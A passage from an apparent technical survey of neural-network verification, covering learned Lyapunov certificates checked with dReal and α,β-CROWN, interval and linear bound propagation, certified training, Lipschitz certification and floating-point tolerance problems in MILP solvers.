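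2. **Search for a violation.** dReal receives the formula "x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε, and V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0", with x in D. The first inequality excludes a small ball around the origin.
3. **Accept or continue.** If dReal returns "unsat", the method accepts V and the controller. If it returns "delta-sat", the reported states join the training data and training resumes.

V was a two-layer tanh network rather than a ReLU network because the check needs the derivative of V, and a ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks. The controller was linear, and training started from the standard solution for a linear approximation of the system. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) later used neural networks for both the controller and the Lyapunov function, and *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) applied the same kind of loop to barrier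 certificates.

Training does not guarantee that a network satisfies the conditions everywhere, since it can satisfy them at every sampled state and violate them between samples. The method accepts a network only after the solver returns "unsat". That answer is exact for any δ, so it proves both inequalities at every state in D outside the excluded ball.

A "delta-sat" state may still satisfy the conditions. Chang and colleagues point out that such spurious counterexamples don't affect correctness, because they are added to the training data as unlabelled samples. But they may not help training either. At a state where V > 0 and V̇ < 0, both maxima in the training objective and their gradients are zero, so there is nothing to correct. dReal may then report the same state or a nearby one again, and the loop can stall even though the function is already valid.

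Lowering δ makes this less likely. Another remedy is to train for a margin, for instance by penalising V̇(x) + m instead of V̇(x) for some m larger than δ. If the formula treats V and V̇ as single functions, dReal must return "unsat" when V stays above δ and V̇ stays below −δ throughout the region and slightly past the edge of the ball.

### Why the equilibrium needs special treatment

Training cannot produce such a margin at the equilibrium. Since V(0) = 0 and f(0) = 0, both V and V̇ are zero there, and by continuity their magnitudes are below any given δ > 0 at states close enough to it. The origin satisfies even the unweakened condition V(x) ≤ 0, so dReal could never return "unsat" unless the query excluded a ball around the origin.

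The ball has to be large compared with δ, because the weakening also relaxes the inequality that defines it, to x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε − δ. In the example dx/dt = −x with V(x) = x², any state with x² ≥ ε − δ and x² ≤ δ satisfies the weakened formula. Such states exist whenever ε ≤ 2δ, and dReal may then report a false counterexample to a valid Lyapunov function. Chang and colleagues trained with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, then checked the results again with ε between 0.01 and 0.04.

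Learned functions also have real violations near the origin, where f(x) is approximately Ax for some matrix A, so V̇(x) is approximately ∇V(0) · Ax. Unless this linear expression is zero everywhere, it is positive on one side of the origin and negative on the other. Training makes ∇V(0) small but rarely exactly zero. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats counterexamples near the origin as unavoidable, because nothing forces a trained V to be exactly zero there.

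Excluding the ball leaves convergence to the equilibrium unproved, because V may rise inside the ball and a trajectory that enters might come out again. A weaker guarantee still holds if some set {V ≤ c₁} contains the ball and a larger set {V ≤ c₂} lies inside D. V falls everywhere between the two, so every trajectory that starts in the larger set reaches the smaller one in finite time and stays there. Li and colleagues include this in the property they verify. They exclude {V ≤ c₁} instead of a ball, and check that V̇ < 0 wherever V lies between c₁ and c₂ and that no trajectory leaves through the edge of D.

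Whether that is enough depends on the size of the excluded set. Chang and colleagues call disturbances inside their ball "physically insignificant", but ε = 0.01 gives the ball a radius of 0.1, and the region they certify for a two-link balancing robot has a radius of only 0.5. A state error of 0.1 radians entirely in one joint angle is almost six degrees, which could well matter to an engineer.

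Li and colleagues also found a more serious gap, which they conclude makes the convergence guarantee unsound. The controllers in *Neural Lyapunov Control* do not necessarily output the action that holds the system still at the origin, so the origin may not be an equilibrium. The theorem assumes f(0) = 0, but the formula in step 2 does not include that assumption, so the mistake is not in dReal. An "unsat" result still shows that every resting point in D lies inside the excluded ball, because V̇ = 0 at any resting point, which counts as a violation. Li and colleagues avoid the gap by subtracting the controller network's output at the equilibrium, so that the action there is correct for any weights.

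Barrier certificates largely avoid these difficulties. Their derivative condition applies where B = 0, which is normally some distance from any equilibrium, so training can make the condition hold with a margin.

### Could an exact solver replace dReal?

Nobody knows whether an exact decision procedure exists for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. One exists if Tarski's theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, by Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz, proves the converse, but the proof relies on the logarithmic variant of ReLU, which few networks use. Verification of ordinary sigmoid networks might therefore be decidable even if Tarski's theory is not. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

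There is some reason to expect a positive answer. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that Tarski's theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, which concerns the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, proved under the same assumption that one explicit set of axioms settles every statement in the theory. The real numbers satisfy those axioms whether or not the conjecture is true, so a program that searched for proofs from them would never give a wrong answer. Only the guarantee that it eventually stops depends on the conjecture. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* still listed decidability as a conjecture in September 2026.

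Even a positive answer would be of limited use to control engineers, because it would not imply a practical running time. Nor would it by itself cover a pendulum, whose equations contain sine, which delta-decisions also cover.

Isac and colleagues consider a narrower relaxation, in which a solver may answer whether the output can reach −ε instead of 0. They cite a proof that this problem is also NP-complete for sigmoid and ReLU networks, and extend it to any combination of linear conditions on the outputs by adding neurons to the network. For example, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) expresses "and" because it is at least zero exactly when a and b are both at least zero. Their tolerance applies only to the final output, whereas a delta-weakening may relax the equation of every neuron. They leave the relation between the two for future work.

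### How far dReal reached

Chang and colleagues reported these running times, in seconds:

| System | State variables | Training | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan (hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |

The regions of attraction were 300 to 600 percent larger than those from the linear method that supplied the starting controllers. The team also ran dReal on polynomial Lyapunov functions from sum-of-squares programming, an established method based on numerical optimization. Only the pendulum's function passed, which suggests that checking a numerical method's output separately is worthwhile.

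For the fan and the robot, the team relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal. If the relaxed condition allowed V̇ to be slightly positive, an "unsat" no longer proves that V falls, and the check could wrongly accept a V that sometimes rises.

dReal remains in use for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used it to certify a neural controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables.

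### Bound-propagation verifiers take over

Li and colleagues replaced dReal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that passes linear bounds through the network's layers and splits the region where the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN could not previously handle V̇, which multiplies the derivative of one network by dynamics that contain another, so they added tight bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid. They also let the verifier narrow the band between c₁ and c₂ during a run to exclude counterexamples near its edge. Everything already proved remains valid for the smaller band.

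Their example running times, again in seconds, show how much this helped:

| System | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 39,265 | 3.9 |
| Double integrator | 359 | 3.0 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 1,480 | 3.6 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 1,709 | 3.9 |
| Path tracking, large input limit | 114 | 3.8 |
| Path tracking, small input limit | 142 | 3.7 |
| Cartpole (4 state variables) | no answer | 76,443 |

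The speed-up on the two-dimensional systems ranges from about 30 to 10,000 times. dReal succeeded on the six-dimensional fan and later failed on the cartpole, but the networks, regions and exact conditions all differed.

Dimension still limits the newer method. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, with six state variables, Li and colleagues proved only that trajectories never leave the set {V ≤ 0.2}, by checking a band of width 0.00001, which took 58 hours. They had no proof for a 12-dimensional quadrotor. More than a million simulated trajectories converged, but a long enough search found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. Both results can hold because a system can be stable even when a particular V fails to prove it.

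The field's annual competition now regularly includes verification of these certificates. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN more than halved its running time on neural Lyapunov functions with a new technique that cuts away parts of the region that cannot contain a counterexample.

The competition's cersyve benchmark contains learned safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, with one pre-trained and one fine-tuned certificate per task. Each network includes the dynamics, the safety constraints and the controller along with the certificate, so an ordinary verifier can process it. The verifier must prove two inequalities over the entire bounded state space, not just near one input. The first establishes that the certificate is consistent with the safety constraints,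 and the second that trajectories cannot leave the set it defines as safe.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on 12 cersyve instances in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck solved all of them, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six. Three other tools found all six counterexamples but proved no certificates correct. On lsnc_relu, a benchmark of Lyapunov-stable controllers with 80 instances, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 properties and refuted 12, while no other tool proved any.

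## Interval bound propagation and other one-sided bounds

α,β-CROWN, which overtook dReal on neural Lyapunov functions, is a bound-propagation verifier. Such a verifier starts from the input region D and computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every value the neurons can take. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, so the verifier replaces it with a simpler and larger one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses the simplest sets of all, keeping only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron.

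### From the input box to the output

For local robustness, each input coordinate ranges from ε below its value in x* to ε above it. Suppose IBP has already established that the inputs z to some layer lie between l and u. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, rewrite these bounds as a centre and a radius for each coordinate:

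μ = (u + l)/2 and r = (u − l)/2.

If the layer computes the weighted sums Wz + b, the new centre and radius are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The radius needs absolute values because a negative weight reverses the direction in which an input moves the sum, but not how far it can move it.

For the sum 2a − 3b + 1, with a in [0, 2] and b in [1, 2], the input intervals have centres 1 and 1.5 and radii 1 and 0.5. The new centre is 2 − 4.5 + 1 = −1.5 and the new radius is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, which gives the interval [−5, 2]. Both ends can occur, since a = 0 and b = 2 give −5, while a = 2 and b = 1 give 2.

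ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so an input in [l, u] gives an output in [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. For example, [−5, 2] becomes [0, 2]. The same rule works for sigmoid and tanh. Calculating the bounds for the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

The result is always an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce from the permitted inputs, and possibly others. The first box contains every permitted input. If the box at one layer contains every value that can reach that layer, the rules above ensure that the next box contains every value that can leave it, and so on to the output. If the lower bound on f is at least zero, the property holds. If it is negative, the negative values may all be spurious, so the verifier has to return "unknown". Outward rounding preserves this guarantee for the real-number network, but Szász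 and colleagues prove that the interval can still exclude the output of the deployed network.

### The dependency problem

Intervals lose information because they treat every quantity as independent of the others, as with the two factors of x · x earlier. This is called the dependency problem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates it with x − x, which is always 0. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] instead.

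It also affects small networks. Let x range over [−1, 1] and define

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5.

The two hidden values are always equal, so y is always 0.5. IBP bounds each one to [0, 1], which puts their difference in [−1, 1] and y in [−0.5, 1.5], so it cannot prove that y is positive.

Cutting the input range into eight pieces of width 0.25 solves the problem. On the four pieces where x is at most zero, both hidden values are exactly 0 and IBP returns y = 0.5. On each of the other four, both hidden values lie in the same interval of width 0.25, so IBP bounds their difference by [−0.25, 0.25] and y by [0.25, 0.75]. The lower bound is positive on all eight pieces, which cover the whole range, so y is positive everywhere.

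Pieces of width w give a lower bound of 0.5 − w, so any width below 0.5 is enough to prove y > 0. Proving y > 0.49 takes more than 100 pieces on the positive side, and no finite number of pieces is enough to prove the true statement that y is at least 0.5. As in interval constraint propagation, cutting every input also takes too much computation when there are many inputs.

Merging layers avoids some of the loss. Suppose two classes have scores h + 1 and h, where h is a hidden value in [0, 5]. If the program bounds the scores separately, the first is at least 1 and the second at most 5, so the lower bound on their difference is only −4. If it subtracts the formulas before bounding them, h cancels and the difference is exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues do this for the last layer of every network they verify.

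### Zonotopes and linear bounds

Better methods track how the values of different neurons depend on each other. A zonotope writes each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols e₁, e₂, and so on, each ranging over [−1, 1]. In the example, x is e₁, so x − x is e₁ − e₁, which is zero. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly and lose precision only at ReLUs whose input can have either sign.

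For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. A zonotope verifier therefore writes h₁ as x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4, where the new symbol e₂ covers the gap between the two lines. It writes h₂ in the same way with another symbol, e₃. The shared part x/2 cancels in the subtraction, leaving y = 0.5 + e₂/4 − e₃/4, which lies in [0, 1]. This interval is half as wide as the IBP result, but it just fails to prove that y is positive, because it includes 0.

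DeepPoly and CROWN instead bound each neuron between two linear functions. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative l and a positive u, the upper bound is the straight line that joins 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower bound is αz, for some α between 0 and 1. To find a lower bound on the output, the verifier works backwards through the network, replacing each neuron with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if it is negative. This leaves a linear function of the inputs, which is easy to minimise over a box.

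In the example, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, so

y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (α − ½)x.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.5, no better than IBP. With α = ½, it is 0. DeepPoly always chooses 0 or 1, while α-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, adjusts each neuron's α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Because αz never exceeds ReLU(z) for any α in [0, 1], a bad choice by the optimizer can cause a false alarm but not a false certificate.

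### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. It usually splits on a ReLU, into one case where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. In each case that ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. The verifier certifies the property if it can prove every case, and it keeps splitting any case it cannot prove.

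In the example, a single split at x = 0 makes the linear bounds exact, because both hidden values are 0 when x is negative and both equal x, and so cancel, when x is positive. The same split does not help IBP, which still treats the two values as independent on [0, 1].

| Method | Proved lower bound on y (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|
| IBP | −0.5 |
| IBP, split at x = 0 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 or 1 | −0.5 |
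| Linear bounds, α = ½ | 0 |
| Zonotopes | 0 |
| IBP, eight pieces | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds or zonotopes, split at x = 0 | 0.5 |

None of these lower bounds exceeds 0.5, so none could produce a false certificate. Branch and bound also avoids false certificates as long as the cases cover every input and the bound for each case is sound. It is complete if the search continues until it has fixed every ReLU, because each remaining case is then a linear problem. The number of cases can grow exponentially, but a user who stops the search early gets "unknown".

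Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN makes this fast by computing linear bounds for many cases in parallel on graphics processors. It uses a method called β-CROWN to include the conditions that define each case in those bounds, and it adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove parts of the over-approximation. Cutting planes need more care than α, because a wrong one could remove a real counterexample. A program error that skips a case could do the same.

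### Training networks that intervals can certify

IBP can give looser bounds for one network than for another that computes the same function, because the bounds depend on the networks' weights. Baader and colleagues give an example with two networks for the function that equals 1 for negative x, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For inputs in [0, 1], IBP returns [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other. This suggests training networks to have tight interval bounds, an approach called certified training.

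Gowal and colleagues made training with IBP work in 2018. For each training image, they used IBP to build a worst-case list of scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. They then minimised a weighted average of the ordinary training loss and the same loss on the worst-case scores. Training was unstable unless it began with ordinary images, so they raised ε gradually from zero and lowered the weight of the ordinary loss from 1 to ½.

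On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this raised verified robust accuracy from 21.8 to 32.0 percent when each colour value could change by up to 8/255 (8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255). On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, it reached 6.1 percent for changes of up to 1/255. The team checked the networks for the three smaller image sets with an exact solver and counted an image as attackable if the solver ran out of time, so timeouts could only lower the reported accuracy.

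Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results than training with looser ones. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the success of loose bounds to their relative smoothness and continuity, which make them easier to optimize by gradient descent. This difficulty does not arise in verification, so networks are usually trained with IBP and then verified using linear bounds with branch and bound.

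Training on intervals alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, because it penalises the network for spurious outputs. Adversarial training, which uses the worst perturbed images that an attack can find, produces networks that are accurate and hard to attack but very hard to verify. One of De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks resisted a strong set of attacks on 73 percent of images at 2/255, yet his verifier certified only 1.2 percent of the first 500. Most of the difference is probably false alarms, but nobody can be sure, because an attack may miss counterexamples.

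Recent methods combine adversarial training with IBP. MTL-IBP averages the adversarial loss and the IBP loss, while SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around an adversarial image. Neither training loss is a sound bound on the worst case. An unsound loss may produce a worse network, but it cannot produce a false certificate, because training only chooses the weights and a sound verifier checks the finished network, as in the loops that learn Lyapunov functions.

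### Certified accuracy in 2026

The newest methods also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which instead trains the network to match the teacher's output probabilities and adds the IBP loss. Melis and colleagues collected the verified robust accuracies below, in percent. The last column gives AD-CERT's accuracy on unperturbed images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

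| Images and radius | IBP alone | CC-Dist | AD-CERT | SortNet | AD-CERT, unperturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80 | – | 93.98 | 93.40 | 98.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99 | 64.60 | 65.08 | 56.94 | 79.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28 | 35.52 | 35.84 | 40.39 | 53.69 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82 | 27.88 | 28.19 | 18.18 | 40.06 |

On reduced ImageNet at 1/255, De Palma reports 14.1 percent for CC-Dist, more than twice the 2018 figure.

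The combined losses help at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is nine points higher than that of IBP alone, and its accuracy on unperturbed images is almost twelve points higher. At 8/255, ReLU networks have made little progress. Well-tuned IBP comes within 0.6 points of AD-CERT, so most of the gain since 2018 comes from tuning IBP better. SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, does better at this radius, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation there.

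AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist, between 0.3 and 0.5 points, may be partly due to chance. When De Palma trained CC-Dist six times on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 95 percent confidence interval for its average extended half a point on either side. Results also depend on settings. In Melis and colleagues' own runs at 2/255, CC-Dist certified 59.8 percent instead of the published 64.6 percent.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods at a single setting, because every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy and the ranking depends on the trade-off each team chose. They searched automatically for the best settings across the whole trade-off and often beat the published results of older methods, which made recent advances look much smaller, especially at large radii. SABR generally did best where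 ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where the guarantees were strong.

### What intervals can certify in principle

Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, far above any CIFAR-10 figure in the table. Baader and colleagues disproved the simplest version of one possible explanation for this gap, namely that networks simple enough for IBP cannot represent a good classifier. They proved that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that IBP can bound almost perfectly on every box in the region. If f ranges from l to u on a box, IBP applied to the network returns an interval that contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ].

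Their proof cuts f horizontally into slices no higher than δ/2 and builds a small network for each. A clipping step keeps each slice's interval no wider than the slice's height, however much the dependency problem widens the intervals inside the network. For a given input box, slices well below the range of f on that box are computed as completely full, and slices well above it as completely empty. At most two slices at each end of the range add spurious width, so the error at each end is at most δ.

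Any accurate and robust network therefore has an almost equally accurate counterpart that IBP can certify almost as well as an exact verifier can certify the original. But the counterpart may be enormous, and the theorem gives no method for training it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends the result to other activation functions and proves that constructing such a network is inherently hard, whatever kind of over-approximation the verifier uses.

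*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends this existence result to networks that round after each addition and multiplication. Its proof builds functions for which interval arithmetic maps a whole range of inputs to a single floating-point number.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They considered three points on a line, such as −2, 0 and 2, where the middle point has a different label from the other two. Each point's label applies to the interval around it that reaches halfway to its neighbours. The function 1 − |x| separates the classes, since it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond them. But they proved that for every ReLU network, whatever its shape, IBP fails to certify at least one box that lies strictly inside one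 of the three intervals.

This is consistent with the approximation theorem, which allows the network to depend on how close the boxes come to −1 and 1. For example, if we require certificates only for boxes at least 0.1 away from these points, then 1 − |x| is at least 0.1 from zero on those boxes, and the theorem with δ = 0.05 provides a network that IBP can certify on all of them. A smaller distance requires another network. Mirman and colleagues ask for a single network that works at every distance, however small, which is impossible.

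They argue that their theorem explains why certified accuracy is so low in practice. That seems doubtful for ordinary benchmarks, which require certificates only within a fixed radius of each image, not right up to the decision boundary. A suitable network exists as long as the regions around images of different classes do not touch. The failure to find one must therefore come from the network's size or its training, and Wang's result makes a failure of training unsurprising.

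Their theorem about networks with one hidden layer is more relevant to practice. If points lie two units apart on a line and have alternating labels, no such network allows IBP to certify a radius α around every point once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them. With α = 0.1, this rules out 25 points or more, even though gaps of 1.8 separate the regions. The function has to change slope at every alternation. Positive and negative slopes cancel in the function itself, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values, so the bounds widen towards at least one end of the line. The restriction is due to IBP, since a network with one hidden layer can classify all the points robustly. Mirman and colleagues note that two hidden layers are enough for an approximation theorem, so depth can remove this limit.

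### Lipschitz certification

The methods so far compute new bounds for every input. Lipschitz certification computes one constant for the entire network and reuses it. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L·d. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the score of the predicted class minus the score of some other class, and suppose that m is L-Lipschitz. Then at every point within ε of x, the margin is at least m(x) − L·ε. The other class cannot win at any of these points if

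m(x) > L·ε.

The verifier checks this inequality for each competing class. The distance is usually Euclidean. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that the check takes milliseconds, whereas De Palma allowed branch and bound up to ten minutes per image.

Sometimes only the Lipschitz constant L of the full vector of scores is available. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that the classification cannot change within a radius of m(x)/(√2·L) around the input x, where the margin m(x) is the top score minus the runner-up. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. With scores of 4.1 for "stop sign" and 3.8 for "speed limit", the margin is 0.3, so the radius is about 0.21 if L is 1 and about 0.002 if L is 100.

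A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its layers. ReLU has constant 1. A layer of weighted sums has a constant equal to the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The product is often much too large. For example, if one layer doubles a and halves b, and the next halves a and doubles b, both have norm 2 and the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The certified radius is then only a quarter of what the true constant would give, which can cause false alarms but not false certificates.

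An L that is too small has the opposite effect, so it matters whether an algorithm approaches the norm from above or below. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, and measures how much W stretches the result. The spectral norm is the maximum stretch over all vectors, so this measurement can never exceed it. Gram iteration replaces W with WᵀW, then repeatedly does the same to the result. After k steps, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then the 2^k-th root of that number. In exact arithmetic, the final value is never below the spectral norm, because it combines the largest stretch with all the smaller ones.

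For a matrix that leaves a unchanged and multiplies b by 0.9, the spectral norm is exactly 1. Starting power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives these estimates:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |

Errors multiply across layers. For ten copies of this layer, the true constant is still 1, but three steps of power iteration give 0.81. The verifier would then certify a radius 24 percent too large. Three steps of Gram iteration give 1.11 and a radius 10 percent too small. More steps shrink both errors without changing their direction, so only Gram iteration is safe to stop early. Similarly, spectral normalisation, a training method that divides each matrix by its norm, can produce a layer with a constant slightly above 1 if the norm comes from power iteration.

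Even a correct L covers only the real-number network, and Murray found false certificates that result from rounding in the deployed one.

### Networks with a built-in constant

Designers can avoid the loose product by giving every layer a constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices do this by preserving all distances, so no layer stretches one direction and shrinks another, as happens in the example with a and b. Brau and colleagues describe three ways of enforcing the constraint. A penalty in the training loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but they may not quite reach it, so the constant isn't guaranteed. A formula that turns any matrix into an orthogonal one guarantees the constant but adds computation to every training step. The third way is to use an optimizer that moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. The network must still learn large margins, or its certificates will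 be valid but cover almost no perturbation.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) followed the last approach in *LipNeXt* and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. To preserve distances, they replaced convolutions with shifts of the image features. They proved that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, a convolution preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Their optimizer approximates each update to save time, so the matrices drift slightly away from orthogonality, and a projection at the end of each epoch restores it. A certificate that assumes L = 1 depends on that projection. Computing upper bounds on the norms of the final matrices would check the assumption.

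On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' largest model reached a verified robust accuracy of 41.2 percent at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and 22.4 percent at radius 1. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had reached 14.2 percent at radius 1. The gain at 36/255 was small, since an earlier network trained on additional generated images had already reached 40.7 percent. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, Hu and colleagues reached 73.2 percent, and 81.7 percent with generated images and a larger model.

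These figures are not comparable with those for IBP-trained networks. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps if the rest stay fixed, but if all of them change equally, each can change by only about 0.65 of a step. The IBP results at 2/255 allow every value to change by up to two steps.

This approach works poorly for transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the output's rate of change can grow without limit as the input grows, and no single L holds for all inputs. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

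Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that the classifier predicts most often. A clear majority implies a radius around the input within which no change can alter the result. This certificate applies to the voting procedure instead of the original network. Because it relies on a finite sample of votes, it has a small chance of being false, which the user can reduce but not eliminate by drawing more samples.

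## Numerical errors inside the verifier

The bounding methods of the previous section are sound in exact arithmetic, but verifiers run them with rounded arithmetic. Errors inside the verifier are a more basic problem than rounding in the deployed network, because they can make a certificate false even for the real-number network, the only one most verifiers claim to cover.

### From a ReLU network to an integer program

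Complete verifiers for ReLU networks often leave the search to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). Such a program asks for the smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need translating. Suppose a ReLU has output y and an input z that lies between a negative l and a positive u. The verifier adds a variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

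y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

If d = 0, then y ≤ u·d forces y to be 0, and y ≥ z forces z to be at most 0, so the ReLU is inactive. If d = 1, the constraints force y = z with z at least 0, so the ReLU is active. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that can replace the bounds.

A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no d, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes, so tight bounds make the program smaller. The verifier MIPVerify therefore starts by tightening l and u for every neuron. According to Szász and colleagues, it estimates them quickly with interval arithmetic, then improves the estimates by solving linear programs.

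The solver minimises f(x) by branch and bound. It first lets every d take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on f. It then splits on a d whose value in the solution is fractional, and discards a branch if the branch's linear program has no solution or has a minimum no lower than the best value found so far. When no branches remain, the best value is the minimum of f on D, and the property holds if that minimum is at least zero. In exact arithmetic, this procedure is a sound and complete verifier.

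### Tolerances on both answers

Nearly all MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of the constraints. By default, Gurobi, a commercial solver that MIPVerify can use, allows a constraint to be violated by up to 10⁻⁶ and an integer variable to differ from a whole number by up to 10⁻⁵ (Gurobi, *Tolerances and User-Scaling*). These tolerances are absolute, so they don't scale with the numbers in the problem.

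The solver may treat d = 0.00001 as zero. For a ReLU with u = 1,000, the constraint y ≤ u·d then allows an output of up to 0.01 from a neuron that should be inactive. With u = 1,000,000, it allows up to 10. Later layers can amplify the error, and the solver may report a minimum of f that is too low. An error in this direction is tolerable because at worst it causes a false alarm. Tighter bounds on the neurons reduce the effect.

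The solver can also report a minimum that is too high, because it applies a tolerance when it decides that no further improvement is possible. Suppose it minimises 1 − 10⁻⁷·x for x between 0 and 10⁸. The true minimum is −9, at x = 10⁸. But at x = 0, increasing x lowers the expression by only 10⁻⁷ per unit, which is within the default tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The solver may therefore stop there and return 1, and the verifier would then certify a false property. Variable ranges in ordinary networks are much smaller. For a variable with a range of 1,000, the tolerance can hide a drop of at most 0.001, but a network may have thousands of variables, and the hidden drops can add up.

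Solvers can also report that a solvable problem has no solution. Gurobi demonstrates this with a standard test problem whose minimum is about −4,497. Changing the variables' units should not change that minimum. When a script rescaled the variables at random by factors of up to 10⁷, the solver still found the right value, but warned that its solution violated a constraint by 839,220 in the original units. With factors of up to 10⁸, it returned "infeasible or unbounded". The company does not consider this a bug, because rescaling changes how strict a fixed tolerance is. A verifier's problem can't be unbounded if D is bounded, so a verifier that received this answer while searching for a counterexample would treat the problem as infeasible and report that no counterexample exists.

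This is the important difference from a delta-decision procedure, whose tolerance never affects "unsat". Some contradictory answers from an MILP solver are harmless. For example, the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰ have no common solution, but x = 0 satisfies both within the tolerance, so Gurobi may report the problem as feasible or infeasible. The rescaled test problem is different because it has a solution that the solver fails to find. Reducing the tolerances does not make either answer exact, because the solver still rounds. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that for mixed-integer problems the company is "unable to provide a mathematical proof that the solution returned is truly optimal".

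### A complete verifier that missed every counterexample

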